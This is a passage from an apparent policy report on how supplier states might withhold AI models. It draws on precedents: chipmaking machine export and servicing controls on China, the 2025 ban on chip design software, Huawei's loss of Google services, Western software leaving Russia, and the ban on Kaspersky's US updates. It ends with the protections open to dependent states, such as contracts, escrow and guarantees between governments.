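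Newer technology also tends to be affected sooner when a supplier withholds support. Pobeda's older Boeings all flew in summer 2026 while S7's newer Airbuses stood idle. The newest AI models are available mainly over the internet, where the supplier can retire them, while older and open-weight models can run for years on a customer's own machines.

Smuggling also works differently for aircraft parts and AI models. A trader can buy a fuel pump in Dubai and send it to Moscow to put an aircraft back in service, and the manufacturer cannot take it back. A customer can get access to a hosted model by opening an account through a company in another country, but the developer can close the account on discovering the deception, leaving the customer with nothing. If the weights were stolen, however, one theft could supply a whole country, whereas Russia has to keep finding pumps. At one byte per weight,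 a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. But the stolen model would start to become outdated immediately, and the country would need another theft to get its successor.

AI customers can also change suppliers much faster. Bronk estimates that replacing the F-35 would take a decade, whereas the best open-weight AI models were about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. Even if connecting a replacement model to a government's systems took a year, the supplier would have far less time to win a concession than the United States had with Pakistan or Iran.

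## Chipmaking machines and chip design software

A chipmaking machine, like an aircraft, needs parts and engineers to keep running. Its owner, like the user of an old AI model, also falls behind when competitors get a better one. Western governments have barred China from buying the newest machines and restricted servicing of those it already has, so China's experience gives some idea of how blocking upgrades compares with restricting maintenance. In 2025 the United States also cut off China's access to chip design software, then restored access five weeks later as part of a deal over rare earths.

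### How the machines work and why they need their maker

A factory makes chips by building up dozens of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Finer patterns fit more computing power into the same area. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

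line width = 0.3 × wavelength of the light ÷ aperture

where the aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. With the usual aperture of 0.33, they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

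Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the most advanced ones as roughly the size of a school bus. They cost around $250 million each and make their light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second.

Lithography machines need constant maintenance. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The laser that produces the light in a DUV machine eventually wears out. ASML earned about €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold.

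According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, one EUV model processed 160 wafers an hour and its successor processes 230. If a rival installs ten of the newer machines, a factory with ten of the older ones can still process 1,600 wafers an hour, but it would need 15 of them to keep up. Refusing to sell the factory the newer model therefore works like update denial. Refusing to supply parts and engineers for the machines it already owns would eventually stop them, which is more like slow remote disablement.

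### Refusing the newest machines

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. ASML's licence to ship one to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, lapsed in 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML told Reuters it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In 2023 the Dutch government extended its restrictions to DUV machines. ASML then told Chinese customers not to expect licences for the most advanced of these after 1 January 2024, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China*.

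SMIC made advanced chips anyway, about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. It printed the finest layers in several passes on DUV machines, with each pass adding lines between the earlier ones. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a SMIC processor of the generation known as 7-nanometre, which TSMC had started mass-producing in 2018. In December 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that Huawei's latest phone used a SMIC process close to the 5-nanometre generation, which TSMC had put into mass production in 2020.

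Working this way also raised SMIC's costs, because every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 7- and 5-nanometre production. Its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's, so it would have to process more than three wafers to get as many working chips as TSMC gets from one. Phone makers can absorb these costs more easily than AI companies can. AI chips are larger, so each is more likely to contain a defect, and a data centre needs many thousands of them.

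China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

ASML completed its first prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. If the 2030 estimate is right, China will have gone from prototype to commercial chips in five years, compared with ASML's eighteen. But the estimate comes from anonymous insiders, and the hardest part may still be ahead. The researchers have struggled to obtain optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

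Export controls did not keep the necessary knowledge in Europe. The Shenzhen team includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names. China's wider recruitment drive offered signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). The project takes parts from older ASML machines and buys other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Jeff Koch, an analyst who once worked at ASML, pointed out that China also benefits from knowing that commercial EUV is possible.

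Chinese companies have made faster progress with the machines that etch and deposit material. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, roughly doubled its sales between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may work more slowly and China could not quickly make enough of them to replace the foreign machines it uses.

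It is hard to say how much of this growth the restrictions caused. China began recruiting foreign-based chip experts aggressively in 2019, soon after the American campaign against EUV sales started, but it had announced plans to make more of its own chips several years earlier. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued in October 2026 that tighter American rules would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a clear interest in saying this because it would lose sales under those rules. Reuters' sources, who have no such interest, said the existing controls had slowed China for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

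### Withdrawing the engineers

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, American toolmakers pulled staff out of the memory chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

YMTC kept operating, and a year later TechInsights found one of its chips in a consumer storage drive and ranked it among the most advanced of its kind. The company had probably stocked up on parts, and it could still get help from engineers who were not American. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron continue to service advanced Chinese factories, while the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to. Those three still made a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to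 Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, because the rules let them supply many less advanced factories.

The Dutch government can already restrict servicing. In September 2024 it took over the licensing of two older DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, from Washington, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). AJOT reports that the Dutch government then confirmed that ASML also needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Dutch officials could therefore carry out update denial in the strict sense by refusing a software update for a machine in Shanghai and leaving it running as it was.

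The Dutch government has not stopped ASML from servicing its machines in China. Shortly before the new rule, Bloomberg had reported that the Netherlands would let some servicing licences expire at the end of 2024. If that happened, SMIC could have lost the ability within about a year to make its 7- and 5-nanometre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*. The Dutch foreign ministry indicated in September that it planned no extra restrictions, and ASML continued servicing the machines.

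### Pressure on the Dutch in 2026

To close this gap, members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, lists five Chinese companies, including SMIC, YMTC and Huawei, whose factories would lose servicing and technical support.

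The Dutch government strongly objects to the MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill might end ASML's business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales this year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

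Negotiators had by then softened the bill. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them. Lawmakers plan to attach the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill.

Washington lost a similar dispute in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan lifted the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the allies would resist less this time, because they saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies.

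Experts disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. Some cited by ChinaTalk expect every affected machine to stop within a year. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because most of the engineers who maintain these machines in China are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories they already serve. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might supply lasers for ASML's machines, but nobody knows how well they would work. If the lithography machines did fail, China might be unable to make advanced chips for several years. YMTC's survival after 2022 gives only limited support to doubts about a ban's effect, because ASML was still servicing YMTC's lithography machines.

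The bill's wording also affects how much leverage Washington would have. A ban fixed in law would prevent a future president from trading servicing for concessions. ChinaTalk suggests this could help American negotiators, who could tell Beijing that they had no power to change the decision. But Beijing would gain nothing by conceding if the negotiators could not restore servicing. The softer version would let officials approve or refuse each licence depending on how China behaved.

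### A switch in Taiwan

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch, and ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down. A shutdown would keep an invader from using the machines and would have TSMC's agreement, unlike the kill switch that many Europeans feared in the F-35.

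Even without remote disablement, an invader would struggle to run the machines for long because it would have no access to ASML's parts and engineers. Remote disablement would deny the invader the months that the machines might otherwise keep working, which could matter a great deal in a war. The switch's value as a deterrent depends on China believing that it works and that the machines are worth having. Nobody has used the switch, and ASML is not known to have remotely disabled a machine in China.

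### Chip software for rare earths

Engineers use electronic design automation software to arrange the billions of switches in a modern chip and check that they will work before a factory spends months making it. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) reports that these three suppliers hold more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens is German but runs its chip software business from the United States.

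The dispute over design software began with rare earths, metals that carmakers, weapons makers and many others need in small amounts. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, it restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them as part of its response to President Trump's tariffs. The two governments agreed a truce in Geneva in May, but Washington thought Beijing was approving exports too slowly. The US restrictions on design software were a response to this, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025).

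The Commerce Department wrote privately to each supplier, much as it would to Anthropic a year later. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May (Synopsys 2025). At about the same time, the department suspended licences to sell engines and other technology for China's new airliner, the C919. A joint venture between GE Aerospace and the French company Safran makes the plane's engines. NTD's *US Lifts China Export Curbs on Chip Design Software, Ethane* reports that the department also restricted shipments of ethane, a gas used to make plastics, in early June.

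Chinese design firms could immediately no longer place new orders or get support. When the ban ended, Siemens announced that it had restored full access to its software and resumed sales and technical support in China, according to Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025), so its customers must have lost some access too. But firms usually run this software on their own computers under multi-year licences, so many could have kept using installed copies. Factories could also keep making chips from finished designs. The first firms in trouble would have been those whose licence was expiring, those that needed the supplier's help with a serious fault, and those that needed a new version because the factory making their chips had changed its manufacturing rules.

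The engine suspension worked similarly. C919s already in service kept flying, and the manufacturer could finish more with the engines it had in stock. After that it would have had airframes without engines, because China's own replacement was still in development.

American and Chinese officials met in London in June, but Washington did not lift the software ban straight away. Late that month both governments confirmed a deal in which China would ease its rare earth controls and the United States would remove some of its technology restrictions, according to TechSpot's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China*. On 2 July, 34 days after Synopsys received its letter, the Commerce Department told the three suppliers that the ban was over. GE Aerospace could resume engine shipments at about the same time.

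The restrictions also hurt the suppliers. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecast for the year soon after confirming them, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. The effect on its business outlasted the five-week restrictions. In September it told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China and contributed to disappointing sales.

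### Who had leverage over whom

China eased its rare earth controls after the United States cut off its access to chip design software, which China wanted back. This suggests that withholding software helped change a major rival's policy within weeks. Decades of refusing aircraft parts to Iran had no similar effect.

But China had acted first, and its restrictions hurt quickly. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets. No comparable stoppage at a Chinese design firm became public. Washington had to restrict software, engines and ethane to recover supplies of magnets that American companies had bought freely in March. It also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of the magnet deal. If so, the United States lifted more restrictions than it had imposed in May and June.

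China also kept its system for licensing rare earth exports, and in October 2025 it announced much broader controls. It suspended them for a year after the United States agreed to pause a rule extending the American export blacklist to many more Chinese subsidiaries. China probably had more leverage both times, though the software ban gave American negotiators something to trade. Few of the countries that depend on American AI could retaliate on that scale.

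The suppliers' market share may also have limited the pressure. Under the equation and assumptions in the earlier example, which was based on the work of Clayton and colleagues, losing suppliers with 70 per cent of a country's spending would multiply its costs by about 1.8, compared with 4.5 for suppliers with 95 per cent. However, a national average does not apply equally to all chip designers. Chinese software was good enough for many simpler chips, while the designers of the most advanced ones had few alternatives.

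### How the refusals compare

| What the target lost | When it hurt | How long it lasted | Main workarounds | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (China) | Gradually, as TSMC's chips improved | Since 2019 | Extra passes on DUV machines, a home-built prototype | None |
| American service staff (China) | Within days, but production continued | Since 2022 | Other engineers, stockpiled parts, Chinese tools | None |
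| Design software (China) | At once for orders and support, later for most design work | About five weeks | Installed copies, Chinese software | Rare earth exports eased |
| C919 engines (China) | Once engines in stock ran out | About five weeks | None ready | Part of the same bargain |
| Rare earths (United States) | Within weeks | About three months | Stockpiles | Technology restrictions lifted |

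Washington meant the two longest refusals to keep China's chip industry behind, and it partly succeeded. It had not offered to end them in return for anything in particular, and China conceded nothing. The 2025 restrictions, by contrast, had a specific demand attached and an obvious way to end them. The concession came when the supplier offered to restore supply, as it had with Belavia.

Of these cases, design software is the most similar to AI models. A few companies under American authority dominate the market, and the US government quickly stopped their sales to China by sending them letters, then let sales resume just as quickly. Users of hosted AI models are more exposed than Chinese chip designers were, because they have no installed copy to fall back on. A ministry that has downloaded a model's weights is less exposed, since its copy has no licence that expires.

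Lithography is a better guide to how long a lead can last when a supplier withholds its next generation of technology. SMIC stayed about five years behind TSMC, whereas the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, and its rivals cannot learn to make an EUV mirror by studying finished chips. But AI developers can learn a good deal from a leading model's answers, or train their own models on tasks that a computer can check. Withholding AI models should therefore lose its effect much sooner than withholding lithography machines, though skilled staff can take knowledge to a rival in both industries.

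Washington also needs less help from its allies to withhold a model than to withhold chipmaking machines. It has spent eight years pressing the Netherlands to restrict ASML's business with China, and the Dutch still allow the company to service machines there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, so no allied government has to agree before the United States delays their releases.

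Restrictions on chipmaking may also make withholding AI models more effective, because Chinese developers with fewer and worse chips will find it harder to offer other countries a good alternative. A working Chinese EUV machine would weaken this effect. Rhodium Group expects the American lead in computing power to be much smaller by 2030 if China succeeds at making its own chips.

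## Software licences and updates

A chipmaking machine eventually stops without its maker's parts and engineers, but a copy of Windows can run for years after its last update. Software is therefore the closest older parallel to an AI model that a customer has downloaded. Chinese chip designers lost their software suppliers for only five weeks in 2025, too short a time to show how well installed copies work without updates. Huawei's new phones have gone without Google's services since 2019, and Russian companies have gone without most Western business software since 2022. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, is a different case because the US government stopped its updates to customers in the United States.

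### Huawei's old and new phones

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, then the world's second-largest phone maker, on its export blacklist. Huawei's phones ran Android. Google publishes Android's basic code for anyone to use, but its app store, maps and the background services that many other apps rely on need a separate licence. After the blacklisting, Google could no longer provide those apps and services for new Huawei models.

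From 20 May 2019, Washington made a temporary exception for dealings that kept existing Huawei phones and networks working, at first for 90 days. The *Temporary General License* (2019), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, expressly covered software updates and patches. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the licence would protect existing phone users and rural broadband networks (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). Some small American telephone companies used Huawei equipment, so cutting off all support would have hurt Americans too.

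The department extended the licence several times. In February 2020 Google said it was still providing security updates for Huawei models released by 16 May 2019, as Gizmodo reported. The licence lapsed on 13 August 2020. Android Authority's *Huawei's US license has expired* (2020) warned that older phones could stop getting Android updates, but Huawei said there would be "no impact" and promised to keep supplying them.

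### Sales at home and abroad

China blocks Google's services, so Chinese buyers lost nothing they had been using, as Fortune (2019) pointed out. Huawei shipped 142 million phones in China in 2019, up from 104.8 million the year before, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei stays strong in China as Apple tumbles and market shrinks*. It shipped 240.6 million worldwide, so about 99 million went abroad, down from roughly 101 million in 2018. The drop abroad after May was much larger than these annual totals suggest, because Huawei had been growing quickly there until then.

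| Quarter | Change in China from a year earlier | Change abroad from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2019 | Up 11% | Down about 25% |
| Second quarter of 2020 | Up 8% | Down about 27% |
| Last quarter of 2020 | Down 44% | Down 41% |

The effect of losing Google is clearest in the last quarter of 2019, because the pandemic had not yet reached Huawei's foreign markets and the company could still buy chips. Canalys' *Global smartphone market grows again in Q4 2019* reports that Huawei's worldwide shipments fell by 7 per cent. Since shipments in China grew, those abroad must have fallen by about a quarter.

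The pandemic could explain much of Huawei's fall abroad in the second quarter of 2020. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei now #1 global smartphone vendor*, Samsung's worldwide shipments fell by 30 per cent in the same quarter, even though Samsung still had Google's services.

A worse problem for Huawei by the end of 2020 was a separate US rule that had cut it off from the factories that made its most advanced chips. Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021) attributes Huawei's fall in China to a lack of supply. Huawei had stockpiled chips beforehand, which helped to cut its cash flow by 61.5 per cent, according to Fortune (2021). PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%* reports that Huawei's worldwide shipments fell by more than 81 per cent in 2021. Part of the drop came from selling Honor, its cheaper brand, in November 2020.

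### Losing updates and losing an ecosystem

A product's ecosystem is the set of apps and services that work with it, most of which other companies make. A phone that stops getting updates becomes less secure and misses new features but otherwise works much as before, whereas a phone sold without Google's services lacks Google Maps, YouTube and the usual source of other apps from the start.

Two Huawei phones allow a fairly direct comparison between uncertain updates and missing Google services. The P30 came out in March 2019 with Google's services, but after August 2020 its owners could not be sure of further Android updates. The P40 came out a year later without Google's services, and Huawei updated it directly. In March 2020, when the P30 series was about a year old, all three P30 models were among Huawei's five most widely used phones, according to Counterpoint Research. In March 2021,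 when the P40 series was the same age, it was missing from the list, and the P30 models held the top three places. Counterpoint attributes the P40's absence to the missing Google services, which limited its sales outside China.

The pandemic and the chip shortage also held back the P40, so the missing services cannot explain the whole difference. Still, losing the ecosystem clearly harmed Huawei more than the threat to its updates did. The case is weaker evidence of what an actual loss of updates would do, because the US government allowed them for 15 months and Huawei promised to continue them afterwards.

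Cutting off Huawei also did little damage to Google's position abroad. A customer in Madrid who gave up on Huawei would usually have bought a Samsung or Xiaomi phone, which ran Google's version of Android. If Washington denied American AI models to one foreign company, its customers might switch to a competitor that still had them. A whole country cut off from American models would have more reason to look for a supplier outside Washington's control.

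### The rise of HarmonyOS

Huawei introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2019. The first phone versions could run Android apps, so owners could keep using familiar software. HarmonyOS 5 ended that compatibility in October 2024, according to TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) that this version contains no Android open-source code. Huawei therefore took more than five years to replace Android completely. In the meantime, it could keep using the open-source code, which the US government could not recall.

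In November 2026 Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5 or a later version. In the second quarter of 2026, the system was on 24 per cent of the phones sold in China, ahead of Apple's 18 per cent, but on only 5 per cent of those sold worldwide, according to Counterpoint figures in PhoneArena (2026).

Huawei has also regained first place in the Chinese phone market. Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 46.8 million phones there in 2025, about a third of the 2019 figure, but the 2019 figure included Honor. In the third quarter of 2026 Huawei had 21.1 per cent of the market and Honor 13 per cent, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Their combined share of 34.1 per cent is not far below the 38.5 per cent they held together in 2019.

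Huawei has not recovered abroad. In the second quarter of 2025 it shipped 14.2 million phones worldwide, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Struggled in Smartphone Upselling in Q2 2025* (2025), compared with 59 million in the same quarter of 2019, when it still owned Honor. Huawei counts 460,000 apps in its store, but only 17,000 are available outside China, and Instagram is not one of them, according to mobiFlip's *Huawei feiert großen Software-Meilenstein* (2026). In August 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said the company wanted to try HarmonyOS in other countries but gave no dates. PhoneArena notes that Huawei has broken similar promises before.

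Mo Jia, an analyst at Canalys, described Huawei's difficulty in early 2020: "If it loses scale, it loses developer interest." Programmers write apps for systems with many users, and users choose systems with many apps. Huawei had enough users in China to attract both, but not in Spain or Malaysia.

HarmonyOS gives some support to the argument that withholding drives customers away. Sacks (2026), in *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS*, judges that losing American technology fuelled Huawei's drive for self-sufficiency. *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the head of an industry group, who says more cautiously that American pressure increased Chinese investment "to a certain extent". But few dependent states have a home market like China's, where the government had already shut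 out Google.

The American measures are not known to have changed Chinese policy. President Trump suggested in May 2019 that a trade deal might include relief for Huawei, but the deal the two countries signed in January 2020 left the company out.

### Western business software in Russia

Three of Russia's largest software suppliers began to withdraw within days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Oracle suspended its operations in Russia on 2 March, and the German company SAP stopped selling there the same day. Microsoft suspended new sales two days later. Oracle and SAP make enterprise software, which large companies use to keep their accounts, pay their staff and track orders and stock in one system.

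These withdrawals stopped new sales quickly but left installed copies running. Western governments later restricted supply by law. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of enterprise and industrial design software to the Russian government and Russian companies, giving suppliers until 20 March 2024 to wind down existing contracts. A similar American ban on general IT consultancy, and on support and cloud services for such software, took effect on 12 September 2024, according to Cleary Trade Watch (2024). Four days later the United States began to require export licences for the software itself, from accounting and customer-record programs to those engineers use to design machine parts. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the requirement also covers updates, which made update denial an explicit part of American law.

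The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, described its ban as part of a G7 effort to disrupt the Russian defence industry's "reliance on western IT systems". If the industry still relied on them more than two years after the suppliers began to leave, their departure had not quickly put the software out of use.

Russian companies could keep operating by running the copies they had, hiring local engineers who knew the software, or using unlicensed copies. In March 2022 Russia's economy ministry proposed lifting penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. That June, Microsoft's website stopped offering Windows downloads to visitors in Russia, but users could get around the block with software that hid their location. The extent of unlicensed use is hard to measure because companies have little reason to publicise it.

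Installed business software also loses value as laws and regulations change. Russia raised its main rate of value-added tax from 20 to 22 per cent in January 2026. A company could enter a new rate itself, but if the tax authority also redesigned a form, someone would have to rewrite part of the program. SAP used to do that work once and supply it to all its Russian customers. Without SAP, each company has to pay its own programmers or a local contractor to do it.

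Withholding software updates is especially dangerous when they fix security flaws. In April 2025 SAP issued an emergency patch for a flaw in its NetWeaver software that attackers were already using to take over servers. Russian companies without SAP support had no authorised way to get the patch. They could protect themselves by switching off the affected component, but only if they heard about the flaw in time and could manage without the component.

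Replacing the software has been slow but possible. The Russian company 1C already dominated accounting software for smaller firms, so it was the obvious choice for many SAP customers, and Astra Linux became a common replacement for Windows in government offices. In March 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical systems by 1 January 2025. Large manufacturers face a harder task, because a factory may have spent a decade adapting SAP to its own work. Designers of aircraft and cars also need programs that can handle many thousands of connected parts.

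Losing updates therefore seems to have raised costs and risks for Russian companies without stopping their operations. It had no visible effect on Russia's conduct of the war, which is unsurprising because far heavier sanctions had not changed Russian policy either.

### Why the United States stopped Kaspersky's updates

Many American computers ran Kaspersky's antivirus software when the Commerce Department announced in June 2024 that it would ban new sales. The department also barred the company from sending updates to existing American customers starting 29 September. The ban covered new virus signatures, changes to the program's code and the operation of Kaspersky's online security network in the United States (Holland & Knight, 2024).

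American officials feared that Russia could use Kaspersky to steal data or install malicious software. They also listed the company's ability to "selectively deny updates" to American customers as a danger, according to the National Law Review. The United States therefore treated update denial by a foreign supplier as a national security risk two years before its own dispute over Anthropic's models.

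Commerce did not punish people who kept using Kaspersky, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said they did so at their own risk. Officials expected most of them to stop anyway, because antivirus software depends on constant updates. The program checks files on the computer against a list of signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files. Security companies find hundreds of thousands of new malicious files every day. A copy of Kaspersky last updated on 28 September would still recognise the threats known that day but would have no signature for a virus that appeared in October. It might catch some new viruses by detecting suspicious behaviour, but its protection would keep getting worse. *BIS’s OICTS issues first Final Determination prohibiting Russian Kaspersky software* (Crosby, 2024) describes signature updates as necessary for effective protection.

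Banning updates was also easier to enforce than banning use. Officials had to watch only one company and its partners, whereas a ban on use would have required them to check home computers across the country.

Kaspersky closed its American business soon after the announcement. In September it used its update system to replace its product on many customers' computers with UltraAV, from the American company Pango. Some customers were surprised to find a program they had never chosen. The episode shows how much control an update system can give a supplier over software on a customer's own machine.

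Losing Kaspersky's updates did little lasting harm to customers because they had many alternatives, including the free antivirus program built into Windows. Although the product lost value within days, a foreign government could have gained almost no leverage by threatening to withhold updates. How quickly a product ages therefore matters much less when customers can easily replace it.

### How the software cases compare

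| Case | When the loss hurt | How long it lasted | Main workarounds | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's services (Huawei) | Within months abroad, hardly at all in China | Since 2019 | Open Android code, then HarmonyOS | None |
| Western business software (Russia) | At once for new purchases, slowly for installed copies | Since 2022 | Old and unlicensed copies, Russian products | None |
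| Kaspersky updates (United States) | Within days of the last update | Since September 2024 | Other antivirus products | None sought from Russia |

None of these refusals won a concession from a foreign government. That is weak evidence that such refusals give no leverage, because Washington wanted to weaken Huawei and Russian industry and to get Kaspersky off American computers. Unlike with Belavia's aircraft parts, it did not offer to restore supply in return for something small and specific. The cases do show that slow, lasting damage to companies can put little pressure on their government, even when a national champion loses most of its foreign sales.

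They also show that an ecosystem can be much harder to replace than the software underneath it. Huawei had open Android code from the first day and its own complete operating system within about five years, but after seven years it still lacked the apps that foreign buyers wanted.

### Installed software and hosted AI models

In March 2024, Microsoft told corporate customers in Russia that it would end their access to dozens of cloud products, but their installed copies of Windows and Office kept working. A customer of a hosted AI model could lose access like those cloud users, or like Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who lost their Microsoft accounts.

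The end of support affects installed software and hosted AI models differently. Computers running Windows 10 still work, even though Microsoft stopped providing free updates for it in October 2025. When a developer retires a hosted AI model, customers can no longer use it, and they have no unlicensed copy to use instead.

But hosted models are usually easier to replace. SAP stores years of a company's orders and accounts in its own format, and the company has to move them before it can switch. An AI model mostly takes in and produces ordinary text, and customers can keep their documents elsewhere. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, while Putin gave Russian state bodies almost three years to replace foreign software. A country that depends on hosted AI could lose its supplier faster than Russia lost SAP, but it could also find a substitute sooner.

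This advantage may shrink as AI models become more connected to other software. Sacks describes a framework, added to HarmonyOS in October 2025, that lets Huawei's AI assistant carry out tasks using functions inside other companies' apps. If people come to use AI mainly through such connections, a rival model of equal ability will be a poor substitute until it can work with the same apps. A supplier that withheld both the new model and its connections would then cause a loss much more like the one Huawei suffered abroad.

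## What dependent states can do to protect themselves

A government that fears losing access to new AI models can negotiate better contracts, run models on its own computers, keep copies of open weights, help build a leading model, or find something to withhold in return. Most of these defences do more to protect its access to the model it already has than to secure access to newer ones.

### What a contract can and cannot do

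A private contract can protect a customer from its supplier's commercial decisions. Besides version pinning, a large customer could ask for longer notice before the developer retires a model, perhaps the 180 days that the Pentagon gave itself to replace Claude. A government can ask for such terms in its next purchase, though they might raise the price.

Contracts with a supplier do not bind the supplier's government. If Washington forbids Anthropic to serve a customer in Lisbon, the company will almost certainly break its contract rather than risk the kind of criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened in June. The customer might not even get damages, because commercial contracts usually excuse a company from doing what the law forbids. A Portuguese court could rule in the customer's favour but has no power over the American officials who issue licences. Woodward and Rogoyski note that ordinary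 continuity plans did not cover this risk, because they are written for failures that the supplier can fix.

A contract may help more against informal pressure, such as the request that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Suppose a developer had promised a foreign government each new model within 30 days of its American release. If it then held one back at the White House's informal request, it could not easily claim that the law required it to, so it would have a reason to insist on a written order, which somebody could challenge in court. Developers may be reluctant to make such promises, though, since they often don't know what they will be able to release.

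Software buyers sometimes have the supplier deposit its source code with a neutral company, which hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This arrangement, called escrow, could in principle cover model weights, but finding a safe place for them is hard. The US government could forbid an American escrow company to release them to a foreigner. Sending them to a Swiss company might require an export licence, and developers would worry about theft. A government order could also stop new deposits, leaving the escrow company with only the versions it already held. Escrow would be more useful if a developer failed financially, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider possible because the industry's borrowing far exceeds its earnings.

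### Guarantees between governments

Only the supplier state can promise not to use its authority to restrict updates. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to seek standing assurances like those governments negotiate for energy and defence supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the supplier state breaks its commitments.

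To prevent update denial, an access agreement with the United States would need to set a maximum delay, because Washington could keep a general promise of access to American AI by supplying old models. The agreement could, for example, require that an ally's banks and hospitals get each model within 30 days of American banks and hospitals, even when those institutions get it through an early release to trusted partners.

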